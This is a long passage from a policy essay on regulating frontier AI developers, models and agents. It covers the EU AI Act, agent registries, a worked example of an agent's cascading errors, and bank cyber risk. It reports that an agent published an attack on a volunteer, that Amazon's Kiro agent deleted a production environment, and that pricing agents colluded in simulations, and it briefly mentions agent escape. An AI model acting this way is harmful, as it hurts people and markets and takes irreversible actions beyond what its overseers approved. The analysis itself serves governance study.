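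Research spending also works better as a trigger for one of the paper's two main dangers, unprecedented abilities, than for the other, systemic risk. High spending is a reasonable sign that a company may produce such abilities, but systemic risk depends on how many people and firms rely on a product. A company could spend little on research and still serve 100 million customers with an agent built on a rented model. Ball told 80,000 Hours that different risks may need different triggers, and suggested the number of users for consumer protection. The number of users would also be a suitable trigger for systemic risk.

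### What covered firms would have to do

The paper concerns which companies the rules should cover, and Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the rules should require. The lightest rules would have developers disclose how they train and test models, guard against insider threats and monitor important internal uses, and report dangerous abilities when they appear. A stricter law could require a plan for managing risk, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with a license for each site, continuous inspection, security clearances and formal training for staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan endorse only the lightest approach, saying that meaningful transparency requirements of some kind seem warranted.

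Disclosure is the proponents' best example of what entity-based regulation would change. A law that requires a report on every new model has to define "new", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software. A law aimed at the firm could instead require regular reports on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything the company is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, the company would also have to disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or to add a substantial risk of severe harm. Someone would still have to judge what counts as major, but that question is about danger, which regulators need to know about anyway, and a company could not avoid it by calling a new system an update.

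With so much left open, a law could cover every frontier developer and change little about how they work. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no American law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that all three leading developers have backed away from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years.

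Ball describes much the same gap in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He writes that society relies mainly on faith in the leading developers when they automate AI research. He still opposes mandatory standards for now because he doubts that policymakers could design good ones. That is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure. But disclosure improves safety only if someone can act on what it reveals, and the paper does not settle who that would be.

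### Splitting the company

A developer might divide its research budget among several companies so that none of them spends a billion dollars. Toner and Fist recall that many people did something similar when American law required banks to report transactions above $10,000, splitting large payments into smaller ones.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has ways to see through such arrangements:

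- In company law, courts can "pierce the veil" and hold owners responsible for a company they have misused.
- In bankruptcy, courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- In labor law, several companies that operate as one can count as a single employer.
- In banking law, regulators can look at who controls a group of companies.

They add that evasion would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier.

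This is mostly convincing for companies under common ownership, especially if the statute adds their spending together from the start. Veil piercing is a weaker safeguard, because courts use it sparingly and usually after something has gone wrong. None of these doctrines clearly covers independent companies that each do part of the work. In that case, the final training run can cost far less than the research behind it, without anyone having set up a sham company. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) describes a DeepSeek model built on one of Meta's, and estimates that the final training run cost under $1,000, while all the related research by both companies cost closer to $1 billion.

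### Dangerous abilities outside the largest firms

Published criticism since 2025 seems to concern firm-level thresholds in general, or Ball's later proposals, more than the Carnegie paper itself. The most direct challenge came three weeks before the paper, when Bommasani and colleagues called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. They also warned that a measure like headcount would make OpenAI look small, while covering huge companies that only experiment with AI. A trigger based on AI spending avoids those problems, but it could still miss a developer that achieves a lot with little money.

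Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection seriously. If many small developers could build models that help make biological weapons, they say, rules for the largest firms would still be necessary but might not be enough. A separate set of firm-level rules could cover the next group of developers if there were not too many of them. If there were, governments might have to restrict who can possess or use powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure against attack, but admit they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

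In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball gave a more hopeful version. Supervisors would learn how to measure and reduce the risks from overseeing frontier developers, and enough responsible developers elsewhere would adopt the same methods that society would be resilient to the rest. This depends on a delay between the first dangerous model and cheap copies of it, and the longer the delay, the more valuable it is to supervise the leading developers.

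National borders make it harder to regulate developers as firms. Two of the seven companies on Third Way's list, DeepSeek and Mistral, are not American, and an American supervisor could not ordinarily inspect their offices. Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that regulating AI applications at home is broadly feasible, but that regulating development at the global frontier is much harder, partly because governments cannot easily verify compliance. This is a serious objection to expecting one country's rules to control the technology, but it matters less for stolen algorithms, insider threats and internal deployments at companies with offices in that country.

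### Incumbents, auditors and politics

Heavy rules can protect large companies by making it expensive to compete with them. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond by setting the spending threshold high enough to exempt small developers. Appenzeller and Perault, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue that spending is the wrong test because a startup may raise a lot of money to catch up. They estimate that as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run. They would exempt companies based on revenue instead.

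Their firm invests in such startups, and they were criticizing thresholds of around $100 million, a tenth of the Carnegie figure. A revenue test would also leave out a company that had built a dangerous model but not yet sold much. Still, their objection has merit, because a challenger that crossed the billion-dollar line would take on the full set of duties while trying to win customers from companies that had met those duties for years. Lawmakers could ease the burden by phasing the duties in.

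A supervisor also needs people who understand the work. Ball's later answer is to have private, government-certified auditors check each developer against its own published safety plan, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, which summarizes his June 2026 essay. SmarterX's founder, Paul Roetzer, asks who would take that job when the developers pay so much for the same skills.

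In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) criticizes a similar model of independent verification because the companies under review would pay the reviewers, as bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies. Stout thinks policy should focus on controlling access to the most dangerous capabilities, for example by checking customers' identities. Such checks would help prevent misuse by outsiders but would do little to prevent misuse by a developer's own staff or to stop an agent from escaping during a test.

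Another objection comes from Ball himself, who predicted in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that a regulator of models would almost certainly block or hinder many beneficial uses of AI. He told 80,000 Hours that teachers' unions, actors and therapists would try to use any central regulator to protect their jobs. A supervisor with authority over a developer's whole business would be at least as attractive to such groups. This is one reason Ball prefers several private supervisors with government oversight, although that arrangement brings back the problem of auditors who depend on the companies they audit.

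## The case for rules on models and on agents

Lawmakers can also keep the sector regulators and add common rules for powerful models, for agents, or for both, whoever built them. Models and agents need different rules because a model usually has one known maker, while someone else may have added an agent's tools and permissions. One model can also run in millions of agents. The European Union already has common rules for models. Rules for agents are mostly proposals, although China's cyberspace administration had issued some by June 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026).

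### How the AI Act classifies models

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, according to *AI Act* (2025), a summary by the European Parliament's research service. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market, called a "provider", has some duties, and providers whose models pose "systemic risk" have more.

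Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text, a model enters this stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure in California's vetoed bill. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model in the class by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, even if it falls below that threshold.

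*Article 52*, in the same European Commission text, sets out the procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. When it does, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the classification stands unless the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that its developer has not reported, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

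The criteria for designation include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and the European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that these factors can be decisive. The criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also include the model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it.

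Providers of models in this class have four additional duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, and to national authorities where appropriate;
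- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) counts 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. Signatories must assess four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must test the model with the kinds of tools and scaffolding it would have as an agent. If they find the risk unacceptable, they must restrict the model's deployment or withhold it.

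The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The same newsletter describes an open letter from campaigners and researchers, who complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves and ask the EU to build the capacity to check figures on computing power and test results.

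### Why put the trigger on the model

The best argument for a model trigger is that it can catch a small developer that a billion-dollar spending threshold would miss. Suppose a company with forty employees finds a cheap training method and builds a model that can plan and carry out cyberattacks. The Commission could designate the model even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, because Article 51 has no company-size test. The weakness is that the Commission must first learn of the model's capabilities, and a small developer may not have measured them.

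Compute also gives early warning. According to Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers allocate computing power well in advance, so they know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Tests of dangerous abilities can't give warning that early because they need a model to test. Compute is an increasingly poor guide to ability, but the Act uses it only as a presumption, which a developer can challenge, and the Commission can add models that the threshold misses. This is close to the "first filter" that the California report recommended.

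Rules on models can also require developers to fix faults in the model itself, such as a tendency to reproduce sensitive training data. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this more reliable than asking every agent builder to add a similar safeguard.

Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments regulate electricity directly as well as through rules on the appliances that use it. Electricity is therefore an exception to the pattern Ofcom's Andrew Breeze described, in which governments leave general-purpose technologies to sector regulators.

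Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, would start with a national registry, which would be lighter regulation than the AI Act. She first proposed it with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Developers would register their most advanced models and disclose in confidence how they trained and tested each one and what they knew of its risks, but would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do if they fail to check that a new employee may legally work. If the registry suspended a model, its customers would have to stop using it, wherever the developer was based.

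That would work well for a model that customers reach over the internet, because their software could check the register each time it called the model. It would be harder to enforce against a company that downloads a model and runs it internally, and Hadfield leaves open whether such a company should have to check. The AI Act has a similar difficulty with altered models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify a model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, so some companies that weaken a downloaded model's safeguards may have none of those duties.

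### Registering agents

In February 2026 an agent running on software called OpenClaw wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) mentions the case as one of several recent incidents. A victim who wants to sue over something like this first has to find out who was running the agent.

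Since August 2026 the AI Act has required providers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The Commission's guidance gives agents as an example of such systems, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*. This disclosure does not tell people who is responsible for the system.

Hadfield proposes to solve this the way the law already does for companies. A company that does business in an American state must register there and name someone at a legal address who will accept court papers. A creditor can then sue without tracking down the shareholders. Likewise, each agent would have a public, durable identifier linked to an accountable person or business. If an agent ordered stock from a wholesaler and never paid, the wholesaler could look up the identifier, find the name and address, and serve its claim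 there. A regulator could use the same identifier to decide whose records to demand.

Legislators would have to decide who that accountable party is. Hadfield mentions the user who deploys the agent and the developer of the underlying model as candidates for strict liability, which applies without proof of fault. If agents eventually become highly independent, Hadfield thinks the law may treat them as legal persons that can be sued directly, in which case they would need assets or insurance to pay claims. The register would have to be public because a private scheme binds only its members, not outsiders such as the volunteer.

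Anyone who deals with an agent could also have a duty to check its registration. Revoking the registration of an agent that broke the rules would then cut it off from customers and suppliers, even if its owner refused to shut it down.

A register would identify a defendant but would not show what went wrong. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) therefore combines a "know your agent" register with two requirements for every hosted agent: a tamper-proof log of its actions and a way to pass problems to a human. If an agent sent savings to the wrong account, for example, a good log could show whether the model misread a number or the software skipped a confirmation. Regulated industries could add stricter tiers. The proposal draws on a single agent platform, so it may need changes to work on others.

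Registration has two practical problems. An agent that logs in to a bank's website with the customer's own password looks like the customer, so the bank may not realize there is anything to check. It is also unclear what counts as one agent, since an agent may start dozens of short-lived helpers to finish one job. Registering every helper would fill the register with useless entries, but registering only the product would not show who deployed it. It would probably be best to register each deployer's installation and have the deployer keep records of the helpers. The EU does not require any of this. Its code of practice lists identification methods among possible safeguards but, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, does not make them mandatory.

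### Does the AI Act fit agents?

The Commission says that the Act's existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, and that agents are not a separate category. It calls these views "only preliminary". Gardhouse and Oueslati agree that the Act applies to agents in principle, but argue that many of its duties do not work for them in practice.

One problem is the Act's reliance on a system's intended purpose. Most of its rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, apply only to "high-risk" ones, such as systems intended for hiring, education or law enforcement. A provider of a general-purpose agent might say that it intends none of these uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, largely reject that defense. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents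 it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes those uses.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT defines its purpose by choosing what to do with it. The Act's definition refers to the use the provider intends, so the Commission's reading seems stronger. But the guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even when final.

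A provider can still avoid the high-risk rules by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials. If a recruitment agency then uses the agent to rank job applicants, the agency may legally become the provider and take on a provider's duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that this happens when somebody changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A 2026 amendment requires the original provider to supply documents, information about known failure modes, and technical access. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this duty doesn't apply if the provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The agency could therefore lack the information it needs to meet its duties.

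The problems with human oversight are harder to fix with better definitions. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and halt them safely, for example with a "stop" button. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that agents can act faster than a person can follow, and that some actions leave no safe state to return to. When Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service, pressing a stop button afterward would not have undone the deletion.

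As a partial answer, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes software that can pause an agent before a high-risk action, show a responsible person what led up to it, and wait for approval. The paper warns against sending every action to a reviewer, which would comply with the wording of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. This approach suits payments and deletions, which are easy to list in advance. It would be less likely to catch something like the OpenClaw attack, because many agents publish text routinely. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that the Act requires providers to design oversight measures but does not clearly require deployers to use them.

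The Act's accuracy requirement also fits agents poorly. An agent that allocates scarce housing aid has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so there may be no single correct answer to measure it against. Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards that address agents explicitly, and AI Office guidance for model providers. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, which leaves some time for this work. In November 2026, though, the Act's advisory forum was still discussing whether to make agents one of its work streams.

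### What a sector regulator would gain

Rules on models would give a sector regulator evidence it could rarely get on its own. Mätzler describes an AI Office channel through which companies that build products on a model can now report its faults. If the model misreads hospital discharge letters, for example, a company can report this, and the AI Office can then question the model's developer.

But it might not be able to order a correction under the systemic-risk rules. The Act limits systemic risk to risks that are specific to the most advanced models' capabilities and can spread at scale, and much weaker models also misread letters. Gardhouse and colleagues raise the same doubt about discrimination, for example when a model ranks résumés unfairly. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, so the rules may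 not cover some of the internal uses that worry supporters of firm-level rules.

Agent registration would help most with enforcement. A financial regulator could tell banks to accept instructions only from registered agents, and could identify the party behind an agent that broke the rules. The regulator would still have to decide whether an agent's mortgage advice was suitable and what compensation the customer should get.

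## Which existing rules reach an agent's actions

Sector regulation protects people from an agent's mistakes only if a rule applies to each of the agent's actions and binds someone who could have prevented the mistake. A single task that spans four fields shows how often both conditions hold.

### One misread number

A woman in England takes metformin for type 2 diabetes. She learns from a hospital letter that she also has chronic kidney disease. The letter lists her kidney function as 58, and a healthy figure is about 90 or more. She subscribes to a general-purpose agent that can use her email, bank account, investment platform and pill-reminder app. She asks it to sort out her medicines, money, insurance and work. The agent misreads the 58 as 28, which would mean severe disease.

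The agent's next steps would make some sense if 28 were right. It removes metformin from her pill schedule, because British guidance is to avoid the drug below 30. It sells her stock market fund and breaks a fixed-term savings account to raise cash. It cancels her income protection insurance, which would replace part of her pay if she became too ill to work, and applies for a more generous policy. Then it tells her employer that she has severe kidney disease and wants to halve her hours. A month later her blood sugar is climbing, the new insurer has turned her down and her pay has halved.

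### Medication

A patient can stop taking a tablet without anyone's approval. If the agent had recommended a different drug instead, a doctor would have had to prescribe it and a pharmacist to dispense it. Both answer to professional regulators, and either might have noticed the error.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, regulates software that counts as a medical device. As in EU and American law, the test is whether the maker intends a medical purpose. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and the law firm AWO examined this test in a study of AI assistants and the law of England and Wales. Smakman (2025) summarizes the study in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* and says that an assistant marketed for "wellbeing or emotional support" is unlikely to meet the test. An agent sold for general errands probably wouldn't meet it either.

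Regulators know that products drift beyond their stated purpose. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a 2026 workshop on how new functions, links to other systems and real-world use can change a product's legal status. One of the products was TORTUS, a voice tool for clinicians based on a large language model, which its maker already declares a Class I device, the lowest-risk class. A developer that disclaims medical use of its general-purpose agent has made no such declaration, so the MHRA has much less basis for acting.

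The patient could sue after the harm. Strict product liability would mean she didn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but in Britain it probably doesn't cover standalone software. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed legal panel, says it would cover AI built into a smart fridge, for example, but generally not AI on its own, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a patient in France may soon have an easier claim than one in England. The directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026.

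When a clinic uses the software, the same gap can shift liability to its staff. The Medical Protection Society has warned that clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for a defective system, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*.

### Savings

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms, including the bank and the investment platform, treat customers. The DRCF explains that the FCA has no special requirements for AI agents, and that its ordinary rules apply when a firm builds an agent into a regulated service. Here, though, the customer brought her own agent, and the bank and the platform followed valid instructions from her account.

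The developer might have duties of its own. Recommending the sale of a particular fund is a regulated activity in Britain, so a developer whose agent does this as a business may need the FCA's authorization, whatever it calls the product. It is unsettled whether an agent that sells a fund on a vague instruction to "sort out my money" has given advice, managed an investment or done neither. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that a finance agent comes under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, if it gives investment advice.

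The early withdrawal from the savings account is different because advice about ordinary deposits is not a regulated activity. She lost a year's interest, but the money went to the right place, and no financial rule required anyone to ask whether she needed the money.

If the agent had paid the wrong person, American law might not have protected the customer. Federal rules protect consumers against unauthorized electronic transfers, but generally not when the customer gave the person making the transfer access to the account. It isn't clear whether software counts as a "person" for this purpose, and a bank would have reason to argue that it does.

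### Insurance

Both insurers answer to the FCA and, because they handle health data, to the ICO. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, so the old insurer might have to warn a customer that her diagnosis will make replacement cover expensive or impossible to get. But if the agent is handling the cancellation, the warning may reach only the agent. The DRCF calls part of this problem "action bundling", meaning that an agent can compare products, accept terms and pay almost at once, without the user experiencing each step as a separate decision.

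British law also requires the customer to take reasonable care when she answers an insurer's questions. If the agent had made the opposite mistake and told the new insurer that she was healthy, she would have received the policy, but the insurer might later have reduced or refused a claim. The law puts this duty on the customer because she normally knows her own health best, but when an agent fills in the form, she may not know what answers it gave.

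In insurance, EU rules focus on the insurer's software. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies a customer-service agent as high-risk under the AI Act once it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. The high-risk duties would not apply to an agent just because a customer used it to apply for an insurance policy.

### The letter to the employer

In England and Wales, anyone can charge for drafting a letter about employment rights, because only certain tasks, such as representing a client in court, require an authorized lawyer. Research for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, found that almost all existing standards for consumer legal AI were either designed for something else or voluntary and unenforceable, according to New Law Journal's *Regulator finds gaps in AI safeguards*. Consumers in the same research wanted an AI tool to get their informed consent before any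 consequential action, a safeguard that would probably have stopped this letter.

American states have stricter rules about who may practice law. The DRCF mentions a New York bill, under consideration in March 2026, that would stop chatbots from giving legal or medical advice that normally requires a license.

Once the letter arrives, the employer must not discriminate against a disabled employee, a duty the EHRC enforces, and must protect her health data, a duty the ICO enforces. But neither duty requires the employer to suspect that a request from her own email address contains the wrong diagnosis. The number 28 is inaccurate, and the developer also has data protection duties, including one to keep personal data accurate.

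### Suing afterward

According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in a July 2026 statement that English common law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI as courts extend existing principles case by case. The usual test for causation asks whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that the taskforce thinks this test can work for AI, and that a tool's autonomy often makes no difference to what caused the loss. The taskforce accepts that causation will sometimes be difficult.

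Employers are often liable for their employees' negligence, but Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains that this rule concerns harm caused by "another", and the law does not treat AI as another person. It suggests relying instead on duties that a firm cannot delegate. Those duties would help in a claim against a hospital or bank that chose to use an agent, but not much in this case, where the patient chose it herself.

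She could easily show that the agent misread the letter, because she has the letter and the altered pill schedule. Showing that the developer fell below the required standard of care would be harder. Smakman says this standard is poorly defined for AI assistants, and that a user's data rights cover general information about processing, not how the assistant behaved in one case. Her own failure to check the agent's work could also count against her. The taskforce is probably right that a court could compensate her, but few people would sue a large technology company over a year's interest.

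The table sums up the position in England. "Double-covered" means that at least two authorities supervise someone involved in the action. "After harm only" means that no one has to check the action beforehand, but a lawsuit or a penalty may follow. "Uncovered" means that no regulator is responsible for the decision and it is doubtful that a legal claim would succeed.

| Action | Who has a duty | Could they have caught the error? | Coverage |
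|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a different drug | Doctor and pharmacist | Probably | Double-covered |
| Stopping metformin | Developer, through general consumer and negligence law | Partly, with better testing or a request to confirm | After harm only |
| Selling the fund | Platform, and perhaps the developer | Platform no, developer partly | FCA rules if it counts as a regulated activity, otherwise after harm only |
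| Breaking the savings account | Bank, but only to carry out the instruction | No | Uncovered |
| Switching insurance | Both insurers, and the customer for her answers | Old insurer, if its warning reached her | Double-covered |
| Writing to the employer | Developer, for the accuracy of her data | Partly | After harm only |
| Acting on the letter | Employer | Only by asking her | Double-covered |

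Two authorities supervised both insurers, but this did not protect her when the agent switched her insurance, because the insurers did not know about the misreading.

### What four British regulators found

The DRCF's four members are the FCA, the ICO, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law. For their March 2026 paper, staff reviewed existing research, invited views from industry, academics and civil society, and held workshops. In one workshop, specialists from each regulator considered four futures, in which agents were either more or less capable and either widely or rarely used, and looked for places where their powers might reinforce each other or conflict. The paper is a foresight exercise and does not state any regulator's policy.

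Its main example is an assistant that a large retailer deploys to recommend products, arrange deliveries and issue refunds. All four remits could apply:

- the ICO's, if the assistant makes significant decisions about people automatically, such as whether to offer them credit;
- the FCA's, if it recommends store credit or insurance;
- Ofcom's, if it gathers information from several websites and so counts as a search service under the Online Safety Act;
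- the CMA's, if it wrongly affects a refund, misleads a customer or colludes with competitors over prices.

The four regulators agree that "AI agents do not fall outside existing UK regimes". They are probably right about their own regimes. The retailer is also an easy case, because one company controls the assistant. The DRCF says it considered only risks within its members' mandates. None of them regulates medicines, legal services or discrimination at work, so its conclusion covers the savings, the insurance and the handling of data in the kidney example, but not the decision to stop metformin.

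The paper describes several governance problems besides cascading errors. As agents exchange data without human involvement, it may become harder to establish which company controls the data and so must comply with data protection law. Consumers may not know where to complain. The ICO expects organizations to keep logs that show how an agent reached a decision, but some companies told the DRCF that monitoring every step of a system with several agents is impractical. They would prefer regulators to judge the results. That could work for refunds, where mistakes are soon noticed, but much less well for a missing tablet.

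Some harms may appear only when many agents interact, so each agent could look harmless when examined alone. In experiments that the DRCF reviews, agents built on language models repeatedly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and others divided up markets between them. These were simulations, so they don't show that shops' agents do this now. If they did, the CMA might struggle to act, because competition law generally prohibits agreements and coordination between firms, not price rises that happen without any contact between them.

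### Where the legal studies differ

*AI Agents Under EU Law* is a compliance guide for companies that build agents. It sorts agents into nine categories, such as recruitment, coding and accounting, and lists the laws that each category's typical actions can trigger. It covers the AI Act and eight other sets of EU rules, including laws on data protection, cybersecurity and online platforms. Which rules apply depends more on the agent's field, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects than on how the software works.

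The paper recommends that a provider start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A company that sells a recruitment agent can compile this inventory. The provider of a general-purpose agent can list the tools it connects, but it cannot list every task customers will use the agent for, so the advice is hardest to follow for agents used in the most sectors.

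The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. Taken literally, this would make it illegal to sell such an agent in the EU for a high-risk use once the requirements apply, so the Act overregulates these agents, at least on paper.

A study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and AWO tested the law of England and Wales on four hypothetical AI assistants: one for mental wellbeing, one that manages purchases and investments, one that gives legal advice, and a companion whose political views gradually influence the user. It found that the law covered all four poorly. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) reports the study's conclusion that the law provides "no meaningful protection" against harm from AI assistants. Wiggin quotes the study's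 finding that where the law does apply, it is "an awkward fit with real-world protection".

All three accept that some existing law applies to agents. The DRCF and the Ada Lovelace Institute reach opposite conclusions largely because they ask different questions. The DRCF's regulators asked whether a company that uses an agent still has its usual duties, and it does. The institute asked whether a person harmed by an assistant could get redress, and usually found that they could not. Both groups chose examples that suited their question, and the regulators were assessing their own regimes. The institute picked scenarios where users were vulnerable or the effects were widespread, so its study doesn't show how often the law fails in ordinary use.

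The DRCF expects existing frameworks to adapt, with clearer guidance and closer cooperation, but Smakman argues that policymakers need to develop new laws. The kidney example supports the institute on medication and legal advice, where general law applies only after the harm. For the insurers, clearer guidance might be enough, such as a rule that a cancellation warning must reach the customer herself.

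### Mythos and the banks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Financial authorities thought it could endanger banks even if no bank used it. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that the model dominated discussions at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us".

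The authorities moved quickly. Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the big Wall Street banks and that British regulators arranged to brief banks, insurers and exchanges. Wall Street banks had also begun testing the model themselves, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). On April 22, an industry group convened by the Bank of England declared the sector "prepared" (Bloomberg, *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says*, 2026). That now looks premature, because in July Bailey told the Treasury Committee that frontier AI was one of two main reasons why the risk of financial instability had grown (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

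British and EU rules already require financial firms to prepare for cyberattacks, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act makes some of them undergo simulated attacks, as the law firm Linklaters explains. In May, a joint statement on frontier AI from the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said that boards should understand the risk and that firms should fix flaws faster, keep track of open-source software and suppliers, limit access to their systems, and recover quickly from an attack. The statement says it introduces no new expectations, so it relies on rules that predate Mythos.

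Stricter rules may follow. Bailey (2026) told the Treasury Committee in a letter on July 9 that the Bank was considering whether critical systems need better means of recovery. Firms might have to be able to rebuild a system from scratch in an isolated environment, or have a substitute ready that provides a minimum service. The Bank also planned to consult on managing cyber risk.

In his letter, Bailey describes "engaging directly with leading AI providers" but mentions no power to compel them. Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board on the weaknesses Mythos had found, reportedly at Bailey's request (The Next Web, *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*). Anthropic had also chosen to limit the model to selected organizations. Bailey called restricted access an important part of managing the risk, but no financial regulator could have imposed it. Britain can designate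 critical suppliers to the financial sector, but that power covers the services they supply to financial firms, not what attackers might do with a model.

Pressuring Anthropic through its licensed customers did not help here, because someone can still use Anthropic's model to attack a bank that has stopped buying from the company. Even using the model for defense creates work. By May 22 Anthropic claimed to have found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, and Bailey warned that rushing to install fixes could cause errors and outages.

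Banks also depend on telecoms and energy companies, which the Bank of England does not supervise. When the Treasury Committee asked who was in charge, Bailey replied that protecting finance from cyberattacks is "inherently a shared responsibility" between regulators, government and national security authorities, with the Treasury as the lead department.

Supporters of sector regulation can fairly count much of this as a success. Within about two months, the authorities had warned the firms most at risk and told them what to do. Banks would need these defenses under any system of AI regulation, because Bailey expects similar abilities to spread to downloadable models with far weaker safeguards. The authorities had also judged the danger to be serious but not yet fully realized. Bailey noted that success in test environments does not prove a model can reliably attack a well-defended bank.

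But they could only prepare the likely victims. On September 30 Bailey called for an AI "kill switch" ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). A bank regulator can make a bank switch off its own agent, but to get a switch built into a model that others use, it would need the developer's cooperation or a new law.

### Three kinds of failure

Sometimes no existing rule covers what an agent does. No rule required anyone to ask whether the patient should break her savings account, and competition law may not cover agents that arrive at high prices without any contact between firms. A legislature can fill such gaps but need not fill them all. Few people would want a license requirement for advice about savings accounts, but collusion between pricing agents could cost millions of shoppers money.

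More often in these examples, a rule exists but binds someone who cannot prevent the harm. The customer must take care over her insurance answers, but she didn't write them. A bank must withstand attacks, but it cannot make the model less useful to attackers. Heavier penalties would at best make the customer check more often and the bank spend more on defense. More staff for the sector regulators would not solve this problem either. Solving it requires duties on the developer, which supporters of firm-level rules and of model rules both want.

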